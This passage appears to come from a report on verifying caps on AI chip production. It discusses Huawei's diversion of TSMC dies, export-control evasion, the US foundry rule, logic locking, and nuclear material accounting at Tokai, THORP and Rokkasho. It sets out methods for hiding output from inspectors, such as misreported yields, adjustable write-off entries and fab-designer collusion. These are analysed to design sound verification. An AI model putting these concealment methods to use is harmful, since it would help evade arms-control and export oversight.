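The teardown came too late to stop most of the deliveries. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that a year later TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C. A teardown also requires a finished product, which a laboratory could obtain in this case because Huawei sold the 910B commercially. TechInsights could not have done the teardown if Huawei had sent every accelerator to a secret data centre.

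### Converting the dies into wafers

CSIS's government sources put the number of dies at more than 2 million. Heim estimated nearly 3 million, and SemiAnalysis estimates 2.9 million. The table converts the low and high figures into wafers, at 80 gross dies per wafer. The last column shows the implied price per wafer, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo.

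| Share of dies that were usable | Wafers for 2 million dies | Wafers for 2.9 million dies | Price per wafer, for 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62,500 | 90,600 | $5,500 |
| 55% | 45,500 | 65,900 | $7,600 |
| 70% | 35,700 | 51,800 | $9,700 |
| 100% | 25,000 | 36,300 | $13,800 |

The 55% row uses the defect density that TSMC announced for its 7 nm process in 2019. The 40% row is close to the 41.5% defect-free rate that CSIS gives for Nvidia's much larger processors on that process in 2020. A yield of 70% is plausible for a process that was several years old by 2023, especially if Huawei accepted dies with a bad core.

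No process yields 100%, but the 100% row would apply if the 2.9 million included every die on the wafers, working or not. At a 55% yield, Huawei would then have received only 1.6 million usable dies. SemiAnalysis evidently means usable dies, since the accelerators it expects from them need exactly 2.9 million. Its forecast therefore doesn't allow for packaging losses. At CSIS's 75% packaging survival rate, the dies set aside for the 910C would make about 790,000 accelerators rather than 1.05 million.

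Wafer prices support the higher yields. Khan and Mann (2020) estimated in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* that a 7 nm wafer from TSMC cost about $9,300. At that price, $500 million would buy about 54,000 wafers, which would need a 68% yield to produce 2.9 million usable dies. However, the $500 million figure may not be independent evidence. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so an analyst could have derived the figure by halving the $1 billion penalty that Reuters had just reported.

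Early estimates were far lower. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (October 2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, after the diversion had become public, that Huawei had secured "thousands" of wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. They thought this was small compared with SMIC's own production of 910B dies. Even 10,000 wafers at a 55% yield would give 440,000 dies, less than a sixth of the number SemiAnalysis published six months later. By then SemiAnalysis also believed TSMC had made the vast majority of Ascend dies.

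### What was false in the records

The false information was the identity of the customer and, if TechSpot is right, the origin of the design. No published account suggests that TSMC miscounted its wafers or misreported their yield, so an inspector who checked its wafer starts, dies per wafer and yield could have found every number correct while Huawei received the dies.

A worldwide treaty cap on AI dies would have included the diverted dies, provided that TSMC classified them by their physical design. A cap on China's total could also have included them, because Sophgo, like Huawei, is Chinese. A limit on Huawei alone would have failed to count them. So would any cap that relied on the customer's description of the chip, if that description was false.

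Diversion through a customer's order is easier to reconstruct afterwards than diversion hidden in the yield figures. TSMC knew which customer had ordered the die that TechInsights found, and it presumably had a record of every wafer it shipped to that customer. If a fab reports good dies as rejects and secretly passes them on, there may be no order to look up.

Memory may have escaped controls in a similar way. US rules banned exports of HBM on its own to China but allowed it inside less powerful chips. SemiAnalysis alleges that Faraday, a chip design service company, had Samsung memory packaged beside a cheap logic die and shipped the result to China, where buyers could remove the memory by melting the solder. It suspects the package used weak solder to make this easy. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed the trade had stopped, because revenue at the memory's distributor had returned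 to normal. If the allegation is correct, each memory stack was exported legally as part of a product that nobody meant to use. An inspector who checked accelerator numbers against declared memory supplies would have missed those stacks.

Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei has had data centre processors made on TSMC's more advanced 5 nm process, and network switch chips made there through shell companies. They offer less evidence for these cases than for the Ascend dies.

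A count can also miss wafers that cross the boundary of a declared site. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe two SMIC fabs connected by an overhead track that can move wafers automatically between them. US rules treated the buildings as separate and restricted only one. A treaty that counted wafers in just one building would leave the same gap.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

The US government's main response was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that stops foundries from relying on a customer's word. It took effect in January 2025. Commerce official Alan Estevez said the government was holding foundries accountable for verifying that their chips are not diverted to restricted companies (Malay Mail, 2025).

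Under the earlier guidance, a foundry had to investigate an order if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from analysing the design file, and performance was hard to judge even with the file.

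The new rule instead presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process is a controlled data centre chip. As first published, the rule let a foundry overcome the presumption if the chip's designer was on an approved list or met certain conditions, such as having its headquarters in Taiwan or a close US ally. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company had to attest that the finished package held fewer than 30 billion transistors. From 2027, the limit would be somewhat higher for packages without high-bandwidth memory.

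The rule's method of counting transistors is useful for verification. It multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. A commonly quoted density for TSMC's original 7 nm process is about 90 million per mm², which gives the 910B's 665 mm² die about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. TSMC could have calculated this from its own production data, whatever Sophgo said the chip was for. Splitting the design into smaller dies would not avoid the limit, because it applies to everything in the package.

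The rule also requires foundries to send the government quarterly reports on controlled chips sold to designers that meet the conditions but are not yet on the approved list. The reports list the designer, the product and the quantity sold. They resemble treaty declarations but cover sales, not production. Foundries don't have to report wafer starts, rejected dies or yield, so the government couldn't use the reports to find dies that were made but never sold.

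Enforcement is another weakness. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Harithas question whether the Bureau has the capacity to enforce such complex requirements. CSIS's earlier analysis puts the Bureau's staff at fewer than 600 for all US exports of civilian technology with military uses. It also warns that an approved designer might be tempted to buy dies for Huawei.

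For more than a year it was also unclear whether the rule fully applied. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce a related rule on worldwide chip exports. Moolenaar warned in an August 2026 letter that foundries might therefore think they could again export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. In November 2026 the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the related rule. It also left foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

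### Foundries that make more than they report

Sophgo's order deceived the foundry, or at least the regulator. Hardware security researchers have mostly studied the reverse, in which the foundry deceives the designer. A contract foundry holds the photomasks for its customer's chip, so extra copies cost it little more than the wafers and machine time. It could run more wafers than the customer ordered, or report a lower yield than it achieved and sell the unreported dies.

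In *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (2007), Alkabani and Koushanfar proposed counting chips by locking them. The designer adds many useless states to the circuit. Tiny manufacturing variations give each chip an unpredictable identity, which determines the state in which it powers up, almost always one of the added ones. Only the designer knows the sequence of inputs that leads from that state to normal operation, so the foundry must request a separate sequence for each chip. The designer counts the requests and needs no yield report. They implemented the scheme on standard benchmark circuits and found that it added little area, delay or power use.

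*EPIC: Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2008) describes adding gates to a chip's logic that make it compute wrong results unless it receives the right key. On first power-up, each chip generates its own pair of cryptographic keys, and the designer sends the unlocking key encrypted so that only that chip can read it. In the paper's evaluation, the scheme had a negligible effect on speed and power.

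Locking alone does not stop a foundry from underreporting yield if it has to unlock chips before it can test them properly. Suppose a designer issues 80 keys for a wafer with 80 dies, and 40 of the dies work. The foundry can report that 32 work and keep eight working, unlocked dies. The designer knows how many keys it issued but relies on the foundry to report how many went to working chips.

*Secure Split-Test for Preventing IC Piracy by Untrusted Foundry and Assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) describes a chip that stays locked during testing and scrambles its test results. The foundry runs the test but can't tell which dies passed, so it sends the results to the designer, who identifies the good dies and later unlocks them. The method assumes that yield reports from both the foundry and the packaging company can't be trusted. It requires an exchange of data about every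 die, so a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month with 80 dies on each would have 800,000 sets of results a month. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014) simplified the exchange in a later version, *CSST*.

Newer work has mostly weakened confidence in the locks. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) showed that an attacker with the locked design and one working chip could recover the keys of most of the circuits tested. A foundry already has the design and can buy a working chip once the product is on sale. In EPIC, the same unlocking key works inside every chip, so a foundry would need to recover it only once. *A Critical View on the Real-World Security of Logic Locking* (Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, 2022) examined what a dishonest foundry could do in practice and concluded that logic locking needs fundamental rethinking before it can prevent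 overproduction.

There is little public evidence that foundries overproduce. These papers treat overproduction as a threat, and their experiments test circuits, not foundries' production records. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports that most known counterfeits are used or relabelled parts. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because an overproduced chip comes from the same masks and machines as a legitimate one and is very hard to recognise. But foundries have strong reasons to be honest. A company such as TSMC would risk losing its largest customers over a few extra dies, and many customers receive whole wafers and can test the dies themselves.

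### When the designer also wants the false figure

All of these schemes rely on the designer losing money when the foundry hides good dies. Suppose SMIC achieved a 40% yield on 10,000 wafers but told Huawei it was 35%. Huawei would lose 40,000 dies, enough for 20,000 accelerators before packaging losses. It would have good reason to retest the rejects, compare the yield with that of similar chips and ask for a refund.

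Under a treaty, SMIC could give inspectors the same false figure with Huawei's agreement. Huawei would receive the 40,000 dies, SMIC would be paid for making them, and the Chinese government would gain computing power outside the cap. Huawei's copy of the wafer maps would match SMIC's because they had agreed on what to show. The locks would not help, since Huawei would hold the keys. Someone independent of all three would have to control the keys or judge the tests, which is a task for inspectors.

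Penalties also deter much less when a fab under-reports on its own government's instructions. The foundry rule gives TSMC a reason to investigate its customers because the US government can fine it. A fab following its own government's instructions wouldn't face such a fine at home, and it may be punished for telling the truth. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes companies based in China from its approved lists partly because they risk facing "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. That is a rival government's judgement about export controls and doesn't show that any company has falsified a yield. The same problem would arise if a US designer used a US fab and their government wanted to exceed a cap.

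The parties would still need to share the true figure with each other. SMIC's engineers can't improve a process with false test results, and Huawei has to know how many dies to expect before it orders memory and books packaging. A long-running deception would therefore require two sets of records, with staff at both companies who knew about the second.

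## Material unaccounted for in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards have to work even when a plant and its government agree on false figures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the plutonium and uranium that states declare for peaceful use, and it most needs to notice losses that the state itself has arranged. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, with seals and cameras as important complements. The agency has inspected reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, since 1969. It has a formula for how much plutonium could leave such a plant without being detected through the accounts, and for a large plant that amount is enough for dozens of bombs.

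### The balance equation

Typically once a year, the operator clears as much material as possible out of the equipment and measures everything on site. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as the gap between what the books predict and what the operator finds:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening inventory, X is everything received or produced, Y is everything shipped or discarded, and PE is the closing inventory. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 540 kg, MUF is 60 kg.

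The IAEA's significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. It allows for losses in manufacturing, so it isn't the same as a critical mass. Some critics want a lower figure. Cochran argues in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the official quantities are about eight times too large, which would put the figure for plutonium at about 1 kg. Even by the official figure, the plutonium that the plant in the example can't account for amounts to seven significant quantities.

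But all four terms in the equation come from measurements, and every measurement has some error. Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation that these errors alone would give to MUF. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add:

σ²(MUF) = σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE)

If the plant measures its receipts to within 0.8% (64 kg), its shipments to within 0.6% (47 kg) and each inventory to within 1% (about 5 kg), sigma-MUF is 80 kg, and a MUF of 60 kg is unremarkable. Almost all of the 80 kg comes from measurement error in the receipts and shipments. Measuring the two inventories perfectly would reduce sigma-MUF by less than half a kilogram.

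These error figures are invented, but their total matches the IAEA's standard for a plutonium reprocessing plant, which is 1% of the material handled. The agency set such standards in the 1970s based on operating experience. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication to 4% for scrap stores and 25% for waste stores.

### Random and systematic error

A random error differs from one measurement to the next, so high and low readings tend to cancel out. Suppose the plant receives its 8,000 kg in 400 batches of 20 kg and measures each batch with a random error of 1%, or 0.2 kg. The error in the total is then only 0.2 × √400, or 4 kg.

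A systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction. If a badly calibrated instrument reads each batch 1% high, the error in the total is 0.2 kg × 400 batches, or 80 kg. Taking more readings with the same instrument doesn't reduce this error. If the plant doubles its throughput, the random error rises to about 6 kg and the systematic error to 160 kg, so the accuracy of a large plant's accounts depends mostly on how well it has calibrated its instruments.

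Calibration can go wrong even in a plant whose builders have planned for inspection. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a fault at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in northern Japan. Johnson had led the IAEA's safeguards project there. The plant measures incoming plutonium in a tank of dissolved fuel, using the pressure in tubes that dip into the liquid. The builders had put sheaths around the tubes to steady them, but during trials without nuclear material, air collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. If nobody had noticed the fault, it could have distorted the measurement of every batch the plant received.

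Some biases cancel. If one faulty instrument weighed both the receipts and the shipments, it would overstate both by about the same amount and MUF would barely change. A reprocessing plant gets little of this benefit, because it measures dissolved fuel on the way in and purified plutonium on the way out.

### How large a loss has to be

Inspectors must decide whether a positive MUF reflects a loss or only measurement error. They set two probabilities in advance. The false-alarm probability is the chance of reporting a loss when nothing is missing, and the detection probability is the chance of noticing a loss of a given size. In the 1970s the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards recommended a false-alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 90% to 95%.

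If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the MUF of a plant that has lost no material exceeds 1.645 sigma in 5% of balances, so the alarm threshold is set there. At a sigma of 80 kg, the threshold is 132 kg. A true loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 sigma above the threshold, for a total of 3.29 sigma. That is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

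| True loss in the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm, 5% false-alarm rate | Chance of an alarm, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% | 37% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% | 83% |
| 318 kg | 40 | 99% | 95% |

A state that took one bomb's worth of plutonium would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%. The last column uses the 1% false-alarm rate that the IAEA's glossary now gives as an example, which makes smaller losses even harder to detect. Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much. If inspectors tolerated one every five years, the chance of an alarm would be 23% after a loss of 8 kg, compared with 20% after no loss.

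Only better measurement would solve the problem. To catch a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate, the plant would need a sigma of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput, which is 33 times smaller than the IAEA's standard.

### Miller's argument

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this case in 1990 in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington. Using Rokkasho as his example, he calculated that annual accounting would reliably detect a loss only if it reached 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. The figure is slightly below 263 kg because it implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes a year instead of 8. Lyman (2005) returned to Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

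The alarm would go off at a MUF of about 123 kg, so inspectors could have grounds for suspicion well before 246 kg. But an alarm at any level shows only that measurement error is an unlikely explanation, and the plutonium might still be inside the plant. Lyman is therefore not quite right to describe the 246 kg as the amount that would have to be missing before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that a diversion had occurred.

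According to Lyman, the IAEA had accepted that it could not meet its goal of detecting one significant quantity at such plants, and had adopted a looser target based on the same 3.29-sigma formula. The agency left the looser target out of the inspection criteria it issued in 1991. Some people saw its removal as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suggests that it may also have hidden how little inspectors could detect from the accounts.

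Miller thought that three improvements might change the conclusion: more accurate measurements in the chemical process, weekly balances instead of annual ones, and better measurement of the plutonium in waste. Lyman found little progress in the accuracy of process measurements. The IAEA's standard for reprocessing was 1% in both 1990 and 2001, and the 2022 glossary gives the same figure. New instruments for waste worked well on pure, well-understood material but much less well on the contaminated mixtures that waste usually contains.

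Errors in measuring the opening and closing inventories hardly mattered in the annual balance, but they limit what a weekly balance can detect. A plant that handles 8,000 kg over 50 weeks handles 160 kg in each, and 1% of that is 1.6 kg. If this were the only error, inspectors could reliably catch a sudden loss of about 5 kg by the 3.29-sigma rule. But if the plant still holds about 500 kg and measures it to within 1% each time, the weekly sigma is 7.5 kg and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably catch is 25 kg, or three significant quantities.

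Keeping the inventory error down to 1% would also be difficult. Lyman notes that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator can't do one every week and has to estimate the plutonium in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports an uncertainty of 6% for one of the systems that Rokkasho uses for this. Frequent balances are also better at catching sudden thefts than slow ones. Someone who removed 8 kg over a year would take 160 grams a week, and *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium by the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, notes that yearly discrepancies of less than 8 kg could add up in the same way.

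### Hiding a loss in the accounts

The IAEA's glossary describes two ways to conceal a diversion at a plant that handles loose material. One is "diversion into MUF", in which the operator removes plutonium and reports the shortfall accurately, counting on a large sigma to make it look normal. Because none of the records are false, auditing them would find nothing, and only a smaller sigma would help expose the diversion.

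In the other method, the operator falsifies the records so that the books balance, for example by recording more plutonium in a container than it holds. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the records, so they measure a random sample. An operator can also combine the two methods, so the IAEA recalculates MUF from its own measurements wherever it has them.

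The glossary also warns about "MUF tuners", which are entries, such as discards to waste, that an operator can adjust to get whatever MUF it wants. An operator missing 50 kg can record that 50 kg went out with the waste, and inspectors who have not measured the waste can't contradict it. This is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a fab reporting good dies as rejects.

### Tokai

By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operators noticed an unusual amount of powder sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which staff handle plutonium. Such material, known in the industry as hold-up, stays behind when the operator clears the equipment for an inventory, so it counts as missing, and the total grows every year.

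The operator, PNC, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States on a system to measure the powder without opening the gloveboxes. According to Lyman, the system's measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%. On 69 kg that is about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. So even if all 69 kg was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA couldn't use those measurements to rule out a diversion of 8 kg.

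The IAEA asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994, then shut the plant and replaced the old gloveboxes at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, PNC announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The IAEA's goal for material of this kind was to detect a diversion within a month, because a state could turn plutonium oxide into bomb parts in one to three weeks. The Tokai discrepancy took more than two years to resolve after it became public, and the remaining amount could have exceeded a significant quantity.

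The case can support either side. The accounts revealed a shortfall, and physical recovery accounted for most of it, with no sign of theft. But the IAEA could not get the gloveboxes opened on its own authority, and PNC changed its mind because of bad publicity. A government that was diverting plutonium would have had more reason to keep refusing.

Waste caused much of the accounting trouble at Tokai's reprocessing plant, a separate facility that opened in 1977. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that, over its lifetime, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel it received was estimated to contain, a gap of nearly 3%. Accountants call this a shipper/receiver difference. It arises partly because nobody measures the plutonium in spent fuel directly before the fuel is dissolved. The reactor's operator calculates it instead, and Ehinger and Johnson report that the figures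 for Tokai had a different bias for each type of reactor.

A few months later Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that the figures could be so exact, because plutonium in waste and casings is hard to measure. The figures may well be right, but outsiders could do little to check the largest one, for liquid waste.

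Hold-up can also exceed the operator's estimate. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that by October 2009 the clean-up had recovered 22 kg, and that the French authorities thought the total might reach 39 kg. If someone had taken the excess, possibly 31 kg, before the clean-up, an inspector relying on the 8 kg estimate would not have noticed.

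### The THORP leak

In April 2005 the operator of THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, discovered that a broken pipe had spilled about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed room. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* puts the plutonium in it at around 160 kg, or 20 significant quantities, and dates the start of the leak to before 28 August 2004. (Lyman, writing in 2005, gives an estimate of 190 kg.)

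The pipe fed a tank in which the plant measured its incoming material, so the leak showed up as a shipper/receiver difference. The normal range was plus or minus 0.45%. Modern Power Systems reports that an early sign was a difference of 0.59%, which the US Department of Energy dates to July and August 2004. Safeguards staff were not concerned because it was only slightly outside the range. In March 2005 the difference reached 3%, which they attributed to a mistake in a complicated calculation. A new calculation in April confirmed that 19 tons of uranium had gone missing over three processing campaigns. Cameras then showed the broken pipe.

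The accounts were slow to show the loss, but they did so after other warnings had failed. The gauge that should have shown liquid collecting on the floor was stuck, according to Nuclear Engineering International. When staff reset it remotely, its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres. Operators had also failed to act on floor-drain samples that contained uranium.

All the leaked liquid had stayed in the sealed room, and the operator recovered it, as Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* describes. A British court fined the operator £500,000 for safety failings.

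THORP is weaker evidence for Miller's statistical argument than critics sometimes suggest. By March the discrepancy was far too large to be measurement error, but the staff still looked for an innocent explanation first. Lower measurement uncertainty would not have changed that. An inspectorate also needs a rule for what to do after an alarm and a deadline for doing it.

The case raises doubts about frequent balances, which are supposed to catch this kind of loss quickly. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had announced that a near-real-time accounting system was fully operational at THORP. After the leak, the operator said its accounts were not designed to track material in anything like real time. Euratom had its own access to the plant's data but, as far as Lyman could tell, did not notice the loss any sooner. Nobody at THORP was trying to hide the loss, and someone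 who was could have tampered with the figures that eventually revealed it.

### Rokkasho and the inspectorate's reply

Rokkasho's 80 kg is a forecast of measurement error, not an amount of missing plutonium. Johnson (2009) calculates it in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, in a passage that Kuperman and colleagues quote. The calculation assumes that 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year contain about 8,000 kg of plutonium, 1% of which is ten significant quantities. The plant had no full year of commercial operation that could provide a measured value. Its start-up had been delayed 19 times by 2013, according to WISE International, a campaign group. Johnson had earlier considered an uncertainty of 0.7% to 0.8% and thought it would still fall far short of the goal. At that uncertainty, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect under the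 3.29-sigma rule would be 184 to 211 kg.

The inspectorate answers Miller that it never meant to rely on the annual balance alone. Ehinger and Johnson write that the people who planned Rokkasho's safeguards always knew the measurements would be too insensitive to detect the diversion of one significant quantity, so they designed other measures to show whether the plant was operating as its owner declared.

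One measure is to check the plutonium in process about every ten days. Some equipment can't be sampled while it runs, so the operator built scale models of an extraction column and an evaporator and used them to work out formulas for estimating what is inside. Inspectors also follow the liquid from tank to tank. The IAEA judged a little under 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels to matter for safeguards, and inspectors watched three complete calibration runs for the most important ones.

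Process monitoring of this kind makes lying more complicated. If 50 litres leave one tank, the level in the next should rise by a matching amount, so a false entry for one tank has to agree with the entry for the other. At an earlier plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied readings from the paper chart recorders of 25 tanks. The data were the operator's and had not been authenticated, but Ehinger and Johnson still found them useful because faking several charts consistently would have taken great effort.

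Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Radiation detectors and cameras follow spent fuel from the storage ponds to the machine that cuts it up. Other detectors measure neutrons from the waste to estimate how much plutonium it contains, which makes it harder for the operator to adjust MUF by misreporting that amount. A tracking system checks that each sample comes from the right tank and that nobody swaps the vial on its way to the laboratory. Inspectors can also arrive at short notice.

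The Tokai fuel plant later adopted some of the same methods. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) describes weekly instead of monthly evaluations, remote monitoring of the whole plant, and inspections on random dates so that the operator can't prepare for them.

These measures are meant to make it hard to remove plutonium without triggering a detector, appearing on camera or causing an inconsistent tank reading, but they don't reduce sigma-MUF. The strategy is reasonable, but its effectiveness is much harder to quantify. The chance that a material balance with a sigma of 80 kg would miss an 8 kg loss is known, while the chance that 70 cameras would miss it is hard to calculate. Lyman found no report claiming that Rokkasho's safeguards could meet the IAEA's detection goals.

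Kuperman and colleagues accept that cameras and seals are useful but don't think they can replace better accounts, partly because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch. They also object to some compromises at Rokkasho. To save money, the IAEA shares a laboratory there instead of having its own, which gives others an opportunity to tamper with samples.

Ehinger and Johnson nearly concede that point. Sharing instruments was supposed to save money, but making them trustworthy proved difficult and expensive. They recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible. They also recommend that the operator not see the inspectors' measurements before submitting its declaration, since it could adjust the declaration to match.

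The harder objection is that safeguards depend on the inspected state's cooperation. Lyman quotes members of the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards, who credited their success mainly to "open and full cooperation between all parties." Japan let inspectors into the plant during construction and paid for much of the equipment. A state that wanted to cheat might still allow the cameras, but it could dispute each request for access, as PNC did over the gloveboxes at Tokai.

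At the first reprocessing plant that the IAEA inspected, in West Valley, New York, the plant's customers did some of the checking themselves. They were paying the plant to recover their plutonium and wanted to know that they were getting all of it, so they sent agents to watch the measurements and sometimes had samples analysed independently. The IAEA modelled its own inspections on theirs. Such checks depend on the customer and the plant wanting different things, but Huawei and SMIC would want the same thing if they agreed on a false yield.

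### Material that is measured and items that are counted

The accounts are far more exact before the fuel dissolves. A reactor receives its fuel as assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods. Each assembly has a serial number, and the IAEA classes it as an item. At a site that handles only items, opening inventory plus receipts minus shipments should equal closing inventory, so MUF should be zero, and there is no sigma-MUF or alarm threshold. If the books show 500 assemblies and the pond holds 499, the operator has either made a mistake or lost one, and inspectors investigate.

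Powders, liquids and gases are bulk material, which the operator can measure but not count. The IAEA therefore expects a non-zero MUF even from a plant that has diverted nothing. A reprocessing plant turns items into bulk material when it cuts up the fuel assemblies and dissolves them, and the 1% uncertainty begins at that step.

Sokolski (2008), in *Falling Behind*, bases a policy on this distinction. Sokolski argues that the IAEA can monitor plants that make or reprocess fuel but can't promise to detect a diversion from them in time, and that it should say so openly. Counting fresh and spent fuel rods is something the agency "can clearly do better", but it requires working equipment. At the time, inspectors left cameras at most sites unattended for 90 days or more and could not tell from Vienna whether they were still running, so a state could have removed whole rods in the meantime. Sokolski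 thought that remote monitoring could close this gap, but that no available technology could make timely detection possible at bulk plants.

Counting has a weakness of its own, because an item may not be what its label says. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing fuel assemblies with dummies. Inspectors therefore count everything and test a random sample. The glossary gives the sample size as:

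n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the substitution, and D is the number of dummies a diverter would need. Two spent assemblies from a common type of power reactor contain about one significant quantity of plutonium, so a diverter seeking that amount would need two dummies. Inspectors would have to test 389 of the 500 assemblies in a pond to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the two. If the diverter needed 20 dummies, testing 70 assemblies would be enough. The formula assumes that the test always recognises a dummy.

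Although fuel pellets can be counted, the IAEA treats them as bulk material rather than items when a plant handles large numbers of them without recording each one's identity. A tray of unmarked dies would fall into the same class.

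## A material balance for a fab and the size of the hidden margin

Each die on an uncut wafer can be identified by the wafer's serial number and the die's position. An inspector could therefore account for a fab's dies one by one, which is impossible with dissolved plutonium. But the totals would still balance if the fab had reported hundreds of thousands of good dies as rejects, so inspectors also need to know how many good dies could be misreported this way.

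There appears to be no published material balance for AI chips at a fab. The worked example below is an original calculation that uses round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real plant.

### The balance for dies

Each wafer that enters the line counts as a full set of dies, although the fab hasn't built them yet. Some will pass their test and leave. Others will fail, break or still be on the line when the period ends. Over any period, the two sides of this equation must be equal:

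B + N × W = G + R + S + T + E

On the left, B is the number of dies on site at the start, N is the gross dies per wafer and W is the number of wafer starts. On the right, G is good dies shipped, R is rejects, S is dies on scrapped wafers and T is dies used up in engineering tests. E is the closing stock, which includes dies in storage and on unfinished wafers.

The fab in this simplified example starts 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year, with 80 gross dies on each, for a total of 9.6 million gross dies a year. It declares a 40% yield, so it reports 3.84 million good dies and 5.76 million rejects. It scraps no wafers, takes no samples and ends the year with the same stock it began with. For comparison, in Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario, Ascend dies get at most 20,000 wafers a month at SMIC.

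An inspector who gets N wrong makes the same error on every wafer. If the layout holds 85 dies instead of 80, the fab has 600,000 more gross dies in a year than the inspector thinks, and 240,000 more good ones.

The balance also has to cover every building that a wafer can reach. SemiAnalysis describes two connected SMIC buildings. If inspectors counted wafer starts in only one, and the operator brought in 1,000 uncounted wafers a month from the other, the operator would gain 384,000 good dies a year at a 40% yield.

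A fab could hide a useful number of dies even in the small terms of the balance. Engineers cut up some dies to examine them and run others until they fail. If the fab falsely wrote off one lot of 25 wafers a month as samples, it would keep 9,600 good dies a year, enough for 4,800 two-die accelerators before packaging losses.

The opening stock is a risk mainly when an agreement begins. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its stored TSMC dies within nine months. If Huawei declared a million old dies but had only half a million, it could later put half a million undeclared new dies into accelerators and say they came from the old stock.

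### Comparing the terms with nuclear accounts

At a reprocessing plant, most of the uncertainty comes from measuring what goes in and what comes out. At a fab, both can be counted. Inspectors can compare the number of wafer starts with the wafer supplier's sales records, and the number of good dies with what customers paid for.

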